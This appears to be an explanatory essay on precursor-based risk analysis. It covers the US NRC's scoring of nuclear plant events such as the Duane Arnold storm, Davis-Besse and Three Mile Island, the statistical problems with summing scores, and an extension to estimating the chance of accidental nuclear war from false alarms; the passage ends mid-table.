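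Equipment can fail dangerously without anyone having broken a rule. In 2023 a diesel generator failed at Sequoyah, a two-reactor plant in Tennessee. The NRC eventually decided that it could not attribute the failure to poor performance, so there was no inspection finding to adopt. Hunter reports that the precursor analysis gave scores of one in 100,000 for one reactor and half that for the other, so the failure counted as two precursors.

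For a detailed analysis, the analyst adapts a computer model of the plant to match the event. The first calculation gives the crew no credit for repairs or improvised solutions. The analyst then adds any recovery action the crew could realistically have taken. To get credit for a backup system, the plant must document that procedures for using it existed at the time, operators had trained on it, and there would have been enough time to use it. A second analyst and a manager check the work. Since 2024, plants have had 30 days to comment on every precursor before the NRC publishes the analysis. Previously, only plants with important precursors could comment.

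The scores depend on who calculates them and when. *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program 2021 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2022) compares the programme's results with the quick estimates that the NRC makes to decide whether to send extra inspectors. For a diesel generator that was out of order for 99 days at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the quick estimate was between 0.7 and 5 in a million, while the full analysis gave 9 in a million.

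### Scoring a storm

On 10 August 2020 a windstorm with gusts of perhaps 130 miles an hour damaged all six outside power sources at Duane Arnold, a single-reactor plant in Iowa. Both of the plant's emergency diesel generators started and kept running. Debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of them, so operators opened a bypass. Outside power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours. The core was unharmed, and inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance.

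Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, nonetheless calculated a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 0.0008, or one in 1,250. The analysis gave the loss of power a probability of 1 and every other initiating event a probability of zero. It treated the strainer as clogged and the plant's diesel-driven fire pump, which could have supplied water to the reactor, as under maintenance. It also assumed that outside power could not be restored in the first 12 hours. It gave the diesel generators their usual probability of failing, even though they had worked.

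The standard model did not match the plant, so Hunter had to change it in several places. For example, it did not include the option of bypassing a clogged strainer. To add that option, Hunter needed the probability that operators would fail to bypass the strainer. The method starts with standard error rates of one in 100 for working out what to do and one in 1,000 for doing it, then adjusts them for conditions such as stress and the time available. Because operators would have had about an hour for a 15-minute job, Hunter reduced the first rate a hundredfold and left the second unchanged, for a total of about one in 1,000. Nobody had observed operators failing at this task, so the figure rests on general assumptions about human error.

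The most likely route to core damage made up about 35% of the score. In this scenario, both diesels fail, then both of the steam-driven pumps that can supply water without the diesels, and the staff fail to restore power within 30 minutes. Hunter gave a 90% range of 0.0001 to 0.002 for the total score, but this covers only uncertainty about the model's inputs. The result also depends on assumptions about the model itself.

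| Assumption | CCDP |
|---|---|
| Published analysis | 0.0008 |
| No credit for portable equipment | 0.0078 |
| Portable equipment fails 10 times as often as permanent equipment | 0.0012 |
| Staff are five times as likely to make mistakes with portable equipment | 0.0019 |
| Staff are five times less likely to make such mistakes | 0.0006 |
| The diesel with the bypassed strainer is twice as likely to stop running | 0.0015 |

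The portable equipment is pumps and generators that staff can connect if the permanent ones fail. It lowers the score about tenfold, but its reliability had not been established. Early industry data suggested that portable generators were three to ten times as likely as permanent ones to fail to start. Hunter assumed that portable equipment in general was three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment.

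The preliminary score had been 0.001, which would have made the storm a significant precursor. In response to comments on the draft from the plant and an industry group, the NRC accepted that staff could have restored outside power within 24 hours, and the score fell just below the threshold. There was a good case for the change, since a power line had been repaired after about 23 hours. Still, the difference between the two scores is much smaller than the uncertainty in either, so whether the event fell above or below the threshold should matter little.

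The analysis was useful regardless of the exact score. The NRC simulated a similar storm in its models of seven comparable plants and found no reason to shut any of them down. It also found that the risk was much lower at plants where operators could bypass a clogged strainer, or where some diesels did not rely on the same cooling water. It sent these findings to other plants in *IN 2021-03* (2021).

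### The scores since 1969

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists 57 significant precursors from 1969 to 2023. The list excludes Three Mile Island, where the core was actually damaged. Only four of the 57 happened after 1990, and the most recent was at Davis-Besse in 2002. The scores vary widely.

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: fire disables safety systems | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: instruments mislead operators, steam generator dries out | 0.3 |
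| Beaver Valley, 1978: outside power lost, one diesel fails | 0.006 |
| Shearon Harris, 1991: emergency injection unavailable for one refuelling cycle | 0.006 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: damaged reactor vessel head and other faults | 0.006 |
| Duane Arnold, 2020: outside power lost in a windstorm | 0.0008 |
| Waterford, 2021: outside power lost in Hurricane Ida | 0.0005 |
| Davis-Besse, 2021: diesel out of order for 99 days | 0.000009 |
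| South Texas, 2024: outside power lost | 0.000004 |

The top two events scored far higher than the rest, none of which exceeded 0.03. The Browns Ferry fire's score of 0.4 means it had a 40% chance of ending in core damage. That is 120 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for the same fire, which depended on treating the relief valves' failure as random.

At Rancho Seco, in California, a power supply for some of the plant's instruments failed. This cut off the main feedwater supply, and the reactor shut down. The remaining instruments falsely indicated that a steam generator had enough water, so the operators did not promptly open the valves for the emergency supply, and the steam generator boiled dry. This happened a year before the Three Mile Island accident, when the programme that later scored the event did not yet exist.

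The 2002 score for Davis-Besse combines several faults discovered on different dates. The top of the reactor vessel had cracks and other damage, debris might have blocked a drain, and pumps might have failed when needed. Analysing each fault separately would have missed the danger of having them all at once.

At Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, outside power failed and one of two diesels stopped working, as in the imaginary two-diesel plant. The event scored 0.006, close to the imaginary plant's 0.008. Davis-Besse's fault in 2021 resembles the imaginary 90-day one but scored about six times lower. Real plants have other ways to cool the core, including steam-driven pumps and, nowadays, portable equipment.

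In 2024 the programme received 165 reports. Reviewers screened out 141 immediately, and analysts found that nine of the other 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection, because the plant had filed no event report. Six of the ten involved diesel generators that had been unable to perform their function for 93 to 274 days. One faulty diesel at Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, counted as two precursors because the programme scores each reactor separately. The year's only two numerical scores were both low, at four in a million for the loss of power at South Texas and three in a million for a faulty relief valve there. Hunter (2025) later confirmed the relief valve's provisional score in *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function*.

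From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period. Two of them, Duane Arnold in 2020 and Waterford in 2021, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The other 72 had an average risk of roughly one in 100,000. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of total risk. Between 2012 and 2021, for example, the rate of precursors fell steeply but their total risk showed no clear trend.

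Hunter concludes from the lack of a significant increase in 2015–2024 that safety measures at plants remain effective. This is weak evidence, since most of the risk came from two events. Two events in ten years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one every 40 years to seven every ten years, so a doubling could easily go unnoticed.

The more common, milder precursors can give an earlier sign of trouble. Sixteen of these involved diesel failures from 2022 to 2024, equal to the highest three-year total in the programme's history. That increase was not statistically significant either, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look. Problems continued in 2025, when inspectors faulted Hope Creek, in New Jersey, for failing to identify and correct a leak of water into a diesel's lubricating oil, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S.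 reactors* (2026).

### What the programme misses

Sattison's confidence in reporting applies only to events that plants have to report. Plants usually do not file a report when only one of a system's redundant parts fails, although such a failure can be a precursor. The 2021 diesel fault at Davis-Besse had no event report, even though its numerical score was the second highest that year. Analysts fill some of the gaps from inspection reports and conversations with inspectors. By 2022 the NRC was looking for other sources of data, because plants were filing fewer reports about the kinds of failures they had reported in the past.

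A missing report can also lower the score of an event that analysts know about. In the 90-day diesel fault example, an analyst who did not know about the other diesel's five days of maintenance would calculate 5.5 in 100,000 instead of 9.3.

The programme does not cover security. Reviewers do not look at security-related event reports, and in 2021 analysts left out a cybersecurity failing at Davis-Besse because it had not increased the risk of core damage. The scores therefore estimate accidental damage and exclude sabotage.

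Some dangers are missing from the models. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models only in December 2017, and analysts began to include high winds in 2020. Most models still lack fires and floods that start inside the plant. Analysts score a fire if it shuts down a reactor, but when they score a broken pump, they usually omit the chance that a fire would have made that pump essential. Instead, they use other studies of the plant to judge whether fire could lift the fault over the threshold, which is sensible but much less precise. This gap is considerable because the highest score in the programme's history was for a fire.

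In earlier years the models could not handle some events. In 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or because there was too little information about them. By 1997 there were no events in this category. Sattison argues that a model may be inadequate if analysts cannot place a noteworthy event on it. The list of unscored events is therefore worth publishing alongside the scores.

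Rule changes also make long-term comparisons harder. The programme had no numerical threshold until 1987. Analysts found 63 precursors that year, but only 33 reached the new minimum of one in a million. The screening rules have also changed repeatedly. In the 1970s and 1980s they usually excluded the failure of one safety component if its backup was still available. Analysts later learned that such failures can score above one in a million, so the early counts are probably too low.

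The models have also become more detailed. The first study used one set of event trees for all pressurised-water reactors and another for all boiling-water reactors. By 1994 there were 75 plant-specific models for a fleet of just over 100 reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overestimated the risk of some events.

Sattison concluded in 2004 that it would be inappropriate to infer trends in overall risk from the programme's reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, finds a significant fall in the rate of precursors from 1969 to 2023 and takes this as a sign of greater safety, though it advises readers to consider other evidence as well. The number of precursors probably did fall, since analysts overlooked many of the early ones and the early counts are therefore too low. The fall in severity is less certain, because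 the older calculations may have overstated how serious some early events were.

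## Turning precursor counts into a probability, and how well it has worked

The simplest way to get an accident rate from precursor scores is to add them up and divide by the exposure:

$$\hat{\lambda}_F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i s_i$$

where *s*ᵢ is the score of the *i*th precursor and *T* is the number of reactor-years. A precursor with a score of 0.01 counts as a hundredth of an accident.

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the first report of the NRC's precursor programme, used this estimator. US reactors ran for 432 reactor-years from 1969 to 1979, and 52 precursors from that period scored at least one in 1,000. The report estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's central estimate, although the earlier study counted only core melts, a worse outcome.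 The report started a long argument about whether the sum is meaningful.

### Counting one accident several times

Suppose a plant has one diesel generator and no other backup. It loses outside power once every ten years on average, and the diesel is out of order 1% of the time, so the plant should suffer core damage about once in 1,000 years. Over 1,000 typical years, an analyst would record the following scores.

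| What happens | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 99 power losses with a working diesel | 0.01 each | about 1 |
| Ten years, in all, with a broken diesel | 0.1 per year | about 1 |
| One power loss with a broken diesel (core damage) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | about 3 |

Each row is a fair estimate of the number of accidents, which is one. Adding the rows triples it.

Scoring only the power losses can still overstate the number of accidents. Suppose a plant has two backups and loses power 1,000 times. The first backup fails 100 times, and in ten of those cases the second fails too, causing an accident. The 900 losses in which the first backup worked score 0.01 each, the 90 in which only the second worked score 0.1 each, and the ten accidents score 1 each. The scores add up to 28, although there were only ten accidents. The total is too high because a backup that worked is still scored as if it had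 its usual chance of failing.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists 36 significant precursors from before Three Mile Island. Their scores add up to about 0.96, which predicts roughly one core-damage accident, and there was one, at Three Mile Island. But the first study also included that accident in the sum, with a score of 1, which brought the total to about two.

NRC staff raised this objection at a meeting in February 1983, according to the NRC's *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983). They suggested sorting events into precursors and complementary events. An analyst could, for example, count power losses as precursors and use broken diesels only to estimate how often diesels fail. The programme's present rules prevent double counting within a single event. If a reactor shuts down while safety equipment is out of order,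 analysts calculate both kinds of score and keep the higher one. The rules don't prevent double counting across separate events, such as a power loss in May and a broken diesel in October.

Statisticians also worked on the problem. *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (2017) cites Rubenstein's 1985 paper, *Core Damage Overestimation*, in its review of the method. Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson each proposed an alternative to the simple sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared all four estimators on US events from 1990 to 1993, but only with one another, because nobody knows the true rate. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, used simulation, where the researcher sets the true rate and can measure each estimator's error.

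The algebra in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) shows that the sum is unbiased only if analysts decide in advance which condition counts as the precursor to each accident sequence, and give it the same score whatever happens next. In the single-diesel example, that means scoring all 100 power losses at 0.01, including the one that ended in core damage, and leaving out the broken diesels. This gives the correct total of 1, but it ignores some of the evidence about how bad individual events were.

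Other errors can make the sum too low. When the first study's team rechecked a tenth of the 19,400 event reports, it found four precursors it had missed and estimated that it had caught 83% of all precursors. The models may also understate each score. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that calculated core-damage rates are biased low because they cannot account for dependence between initiating events and the safeguards against them. The Duane Arnold windstorm, for example, cut off outside power and also threatened one of the diesel generators meant to replace it.

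The estimate also depends on judgements about repairs. The first study weighted a failure by 0.1 if staff could easily fix it from the control room, by 0.5 if they had to go to the equipment, and by 1 if they could not fix it in time. The nuclear industry's own institute reassessed the events and replaced some of the 1s with 0.5, 0.1 or even 0.01, but nobody had data to show which values were right.

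### Updating a prior estimate

Bayesian updating avoids the double counting if each observation changes only one input to the estimate. The analyst starts with a prior for each input and updates it with what has happened since. *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) developed a Bayesian approach to estimating core-damage frequency from precursors.

With the standard choice of priors, the arithmetic is simple. The analyst treats the prior as if it were a record of *a* events in *b* years or trials. After *k* more events in *n* more years or trials, the new estimate is

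$$\frac{a + k}{b + n}$$

Return to the imaginary two-diesel plant. Suppose the prior for power losses is worth three losses in 100 years, or 0.03 a year, and the plant then has two losses in 20 years. The estimate rises to 5/120, or about 0.042 a year. Suppose the prior for both diesels failing is worth 0.23 failures in 100 trials, or 0.0023. If both fail together once in the next 100 tests, the estimate rises to 1.23/200, or about 0.0062. Leaving the chance of not restoring power at 0.1,

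$$0.042 \times 0.0062 \times 0.1 \approx 0.000026$$

The estimated rate of core damage has risen from 6.9 to 26 per million years, though the core was never in danger. Successful tests lower the estimate. If the diesels had passed all 100 tests, it would have fallen to 4.8 per million years, despite the extra power losses.

The result depends on the weight given to the prior. If the analyst had treated the same 0.0023 as worth 1,000 trials instead of 100, the double failure would have raised the estimate only to 12.5 in a million. The prior should get a lot of weight if it comes from identical diesels at other plants and little if it comes from a guess.

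### A few events make up most of the total

Three of the first study's 169 precursors account for nearly nine-tenths of its total at the upper end of its range: Three Mile Island with a score of 1, the Browns Ferry fire with 0.4, and the instrument failure at Rancho Seco with 0.3. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that carried out the study, asked in the preface whether anyone could say if, in early 1979, such an accident was to be expected every four years or every 100. He suggested that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to 100 times too high.

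The next report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), covered 1980 and 1981. According to Sattison, the estimated rate of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per thousand reactor-years, a drop of 93%. Plants had made real improvements after Three Mile Island, but most of the drop came from the absence of another event on the scale of the top three. Without those three, the earlier rate is between 0.6 and 0.7 per thousand, and the drop is only about fourfold. At a rate of three such events in 11 years, a two-year period would have none more than half the time, even if nothing had improved.

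From 1984, the programme's reports listed how many precursors fell into each range of scores instead of giving an average rate of core damage. These counts are a better guide to trends because they do not depend on one or two events. Forty-three precursors scored between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 from 1987 to 1991, but only eight did from 1993 to 1997. Chance is very unlikely to explain a fall that large, though changes in the models and screening rules may explain some of it.

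The costs of accidents are even more uneven than the scores of precursors. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) analysed the costs of 175 nuclear incidents and accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost almost five times as much as the other 173. After Three Mile Island, the median cost fell to less than a third of what it had been, but the most expensive accidents became more extreme. The costs fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), with α between 0.5 and 0.6. If α is 0.5, accidents above a given cost are only ten times as common as accidents above 100 times that cost. When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so the average recorded cost tends to keep rising as rare, enormous accidents occur. Assuming that safety did not improve after Fukushima, the study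 estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

The weakness of this approach is that two accidents largely determine the tail. Their costs also depend on choices that have little to do with reactor safety, such as how many people a government evacuates and for how long. The distribution must also have an upper limit, because a reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material. Two of the same researchers later made a calculation that needs such a limit. Wheatley and colleagues took the average cost of a core-damage accident to be about $100 billion and its probability to be one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The expected cost is then $10 million per reactor-year, or 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which they consider similar to the accident costs of renewable energy. They still describe the risk as heavy-tailed. The average can be this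 low even if the risk is heavy-tailed, but a country that has one of these rare accidents must pay far more than the average.

### Predicted and actual core damage

By 2018 the world's commercial power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents in that time: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range of 1 to 10. However, the three Fukushima meltdowns were hardly independent, since one tsunami led to all of them, and Chernobyl's reactor had a Soviet design unlike those in most Western risk studies.

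The table compares two predicted rates with three ways of counting. One in 20,000 is the Reactor Safety Study's central estimate, and one in 100,000 is the international target for new plants.

| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least that many at one in 20,000 | Chance at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor separately | 5 | 0.1% | below one in a million |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 4% | 0.05% |
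| Fukushima as one, Chernobyl left out | 2 | 17% | 1% |

The record is therefore hard to reconcile with an average rate of one in 100,000 for the reactors that have operated, however one counts. The Reactor Safety Study's figure looks too low if Chernobyl is included, but if it is excluded, two accidents would not be very surprising at that rate. One in 100,000 could still be right for a modern plant in a place with few natural hazards, because many of the 15,000 reactor-years came from older and less safe designs.

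Precursors allow a finer comparison. Wheatley and colleagues added up precursor scores in four regions, and listed the contribution of the major accidents separately.

| Region | Reactor-years | Core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, from other precursors | Added by major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full history | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | none |
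| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | none |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (Fukushima) |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

These figures are rough outside the United States because they rely on converting international severity ratings into probabilities. Eastern Europe still stands out without Chernobyl, which suggests that precursors can identify a more dangerous group of reactors. Without the 2011 events, Japan's region had about the same estimated rate as Western Europe and an expected 0.4 core-damage accidents over its whole history, but three happened within a few days in 2011.

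The US record after Three Mile Island looks better for the method. The scores of the 21 significant precursors since the accident add up to about 0.11, and no US power reactor has suffered core damage in that time. Adding the 0.96 from before the accident gives an expected total of about 1.07 accidents, close to the one that occurred. This match is weak evidence, because a single accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. Analysts also calculated most of the early scores after Three Mile Island, when they already knew what a real accident looked like.

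The scores also depend on the risk models they appear to confirm. If a model leaves out a route to core damage, scores calculated with that model will usually omit the route too. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the agency's models had not captured 30% of the notable precursors between 2000 and 2010.

### Davis-Besse, September 1977

On 24 September 1977 a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off feedwater to one of the steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. This valve is on top of the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that controls the pressure of the cooling water. As coolant escaped through the valve, the pressure fell but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency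 injection. After about 20 minutes they discovered the open valve and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed.

Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators again saw a high water level and cut back the injection. This time the reactor had been near full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted.

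The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that several people had understood the danger. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues in November 1977 that operators needed guidance on when to stop the injection. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed new instructions for operators, but the department that dealt with customers worried that longer injection might fill the whole system with water and damage it. The department asked for an answer to this concern, but it had neither received one nor sent out instructions before the accident.

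The NRC also had warnings. In January 1978 its staff wrote a memo describing how a misleading water level could lead operators to stop the injection, but the agency did not alert the plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had been pursuing problems at Davis-Besse, took these concerns to two commissioners six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

Even if the precursor programme had existed in 1977, it might not have helped. The event's retrospective score is 0.001, the lowest that counts as significant, and 29 of the 36 significant precursors from before Three Mile Island have higher scores. At the 1983 meeting, NRC staff asked why the first study had given the event such a low probability. Minarick replied that the plant's event report had said too little about the injection being cut back.

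Analysts had therefore scored a stuck valve, which is not very dangerous if the injection works. They had missed the operators' false belief about the water level, which could defeat the injection whenever a valve stuck open. The belief was a common cause linking two failures that looked separate on the event tree. If analysts had taken Dunn's warning to mean that a repeat at full power had a 50% chance of damaging the core, its score would have been 0.5, or 500 times higher.

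An event in February 1980 shows the same limitation. An instrument failure at Crystal River in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, caused a relief valve to stick open. Most of the instruments had failed or were inaccurate, so the operators correctly decided that they had no good reason to stop the injection, and left it on. This event scored 0.005, five times as high as the one at Davis-Besse, although the operators avoided the mistake that had ruined Three Mile Island. A high score was reasonable, because losing so many instruments is dangerous. But anyone who ranked the two events by score alone would have missed the more important lesson, which came from Davis-Besse.

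### Davis-Besse, 2002

Counting precursors by plant would have drawn more attention to Davis-Besse, which had seven of the 57 significant precursors since 1969, including three within 11 weeks in 1977.

The most recent of the seven involved damage that had been growing for years. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. In early 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly.

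Corcoran lists 18 precursors to this discovery. Boric acid deposits had built up on the vessel head, and more and more of them were rust-coloured. Deposits also clogged radiation monitor filters and fouled the air coolers. An industry group had predicted cracks, and similar plants had found them. The design made the vessel head hard to inspect, but managers rejected changes that would have made inspection easier, and staff cut inspections short.

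Few of these observations would have received a score, because clogged filters and rust-coloured deposits do not disable safety systems or start accident sequences. They were signs that a barrier was weakening, but it still worked. A fault tree usually gives a barrier a fixed probability of failure, but this one became more likely to fail every month. A count of past failures would not have helped either, because no US reactor vessel had ever failed in this way.

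For damage that grows, the useful quantities are how much of the barrier remains and how fast it is disappearing. If a wall has lost 12 of its 15 centimetres and is losing two a year, an engineer can predict a breach in about 18 months without knowing any failure frequency. At Davis-Besse nobody had measured the steel, but the deposits and filters gave indirect evidence that something was corroding. The precursor programme scored the damage only after workers had found the hole.

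### Did Fukushima have precursors?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of them and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

The most similar earlier event had happened at the Blayais plant in France. On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm pushed water from the Gironde estuary over the plant's sea defences and disrupted the power lines. Water flowed through underground passages into rooms with safety equipment and disabled emergency cooling pumps at two of the four reactors and half the essential cooling-water pumps at one of them. The diesel generators kept working and the cores were undamaged. The French authorities then had the operator reassess flood protection at its other plants.

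The Blayais flood showed that one flood could disable several safeguards that engineers had treated as separate, but estimating how often a flood would reach Fukushima required geological evidence. A large tsunami had struck the same part of the Japanese coast in 869, and in 2008 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that a wave could reach more than 15 metres at the site, where the defences were designed for less than six.

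These two kinds of evidence supply the two factors that precursor analysis multiplies together. Suppose that a tsunami large enough to flood the site comes once in 1,000 years, and that half of such floods lead to a meltdown. The rate of core damage from tsunamis alone is then 1 in 2,000 per year, five times the international limit for older plants. Both inputs are guesses, and they are easier to make after the accident. But even with a tsunami rate a tenth as high, an analyst in 2008 would still have had good reason to raise the diesel generators above the water.

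Much depended on small differences. The same tsunami flooded the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, but one of its four outside power lines survived, and the operators kept all four reactors cool. Wheatley and colleagues call this a true near miss. Their regional figures imply a score of about one in ten for each reactor.

By then the warning was too late for Daiichi, and the earlier warning, the flood at Blayais, had happened on another continent. National precursor programmes can easily miss events abroad. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programme covers only events in the United States, so its scores don't include the Blayais flood.

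## Estimating the chance of accidental nuclear war from false alarms

In an inadvertent nuclear war, a country's leaders wrongly conclude that it is under nuclear attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. This has never happened, so analysts can't compare their estimates with real cases, as reactor analysts can with a handful of meltdowns. In a precursor analysis, the initiating event is a false alarm, and the barriers are the sensors, officers and leaders that might show it to be false in time.

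*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives the most detailed public estimate. It describes the US warning system as a series of conferences. Satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile launch, and radars detect missiles in flight. If one type of sensor indicates an attack, officers hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second type also indicates one, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who decides whether to launch before incoming warheads make a coordinated response impossible.

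Most alarms end at the first conference. From 1977 to 1983 there were 999 first conferences, between 43 and 255 a year, and only six alarms reached the second conference. No alarm is known to have reached the third in the United States.

### Three false alarms

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compiles accounts of 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including three well-known false alarms.

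On 9 November 1979 a technician at NORAD, the North American air defence command, loaded a training tape into an operational computer, which then indicated a major Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews prepared to take off. But the radars and satellites, which the tape had not affected, showed no attack, and officers ended the Threat Assessment Conference after six minutes. These independent sensors were the barrier that held. The evidence for the incident is good, since it includes a declassified memo in which a State Department official wrote that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence".

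On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite detected sunlight reflecting off clouds and indicated that a missile was on its way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the alarm was false and did not report it to his superiors. The barrier in this case was one man's judgement. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported it. Baum and colleagues cite a 1999 newspaper article for this account.

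On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a research rocket off the coast of Norway. It resembled a submarine-launched missile that could blind Russian radar with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but nobody had told the radar operators. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert. When satellites detected no further launches, officers declared a false alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the suitcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. His statement is first-hand evidence that the alarm reached him, but it does not show how seriously he considered launching.

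Barrett and colleagues treat Petrov's 1983 alarm as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further, and the 1995 alarm as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference. Petrov's alarm is more famous, but more barriers remained after it than after the 1995 alarm.

### Hellman's estimate

In 2008, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, made an early estimate of the risk of nuclear war. It covers war that starts when a crisis over Cuba escalates, not war from a false alarm. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout from Hellman's course, explains the estimate's four steps.

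| Step | Basis | Value |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could cause a Cuban crisis | Three in 50 years | 0.06 per year |
| The event causes a major crisis | One of the three did | 1/3 |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | Judgement | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| That use leads to full-scale war | Judgement | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| All four steps | Product | 0.0002 to 0.005 per year |

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman considers this a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba.

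Baum and colleagues argue that the first two values should also have been ranges, even though they come from history. Hellman's three events were the deployment of US missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba, and a US plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. If history had gone slightly differently, there might have been one such event or five. One crisis in 50 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 2,000 years to one in nine years.

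For the third step, Hellman used the opinions of participants in the 1962 crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to raise their estimates, but Kennedy did not know these things either, so his higher odds were no better informed. Using Bundy's 1% would lower the bottom of the range tenfold, to 0.002% a year.

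Hellman later replaced this calculation with a simpler one in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* and concluded that the risk of a major nuclear war is on the order of 1% a year. A risk of 10% a year seems too high because the world had by then survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before the danger became substantial. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises like the one in 1962, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

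The argument for the lower limit depends on how dangerous each crisis is. If Bundy was right, 15 crises would have a 14% chance of causing a war, and the annual risk from them would be about 0.015%. If each crisis has an even chance of ending in war, the annual risk is about 0.8%. Hellman's "order of 1%" extends down to a third of a per cent. For crises of this size to produce that much risk by themselves, each would need a more than one-in-five chance of ending in nuclear war.

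The risk also varies widely around its annual average. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk in those 66 years. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022), he compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing it once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk rises from about 1% to 17%.

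Analysts can sometimes estimate the missing last steps from similar systems. Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the fuel caught fire. Its tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have used fuel leaks on other aircraft to estimate the chances that a puncture would lead to a fire and a crash. For nuclear war, Hellman suggests using failures of conventional deterrence and war games that ended badly. But the players in a war game know that nobody will die, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a president would do.

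### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for a war between the United States and Russia. They multiplied the rate of each kind of alarm by the chance that it reaches a country's leaders and the chance that those leaders launch. They did this separately for calm periods and crises, then added up the results. These were the most important inputs.

| Input | Range | Basis |
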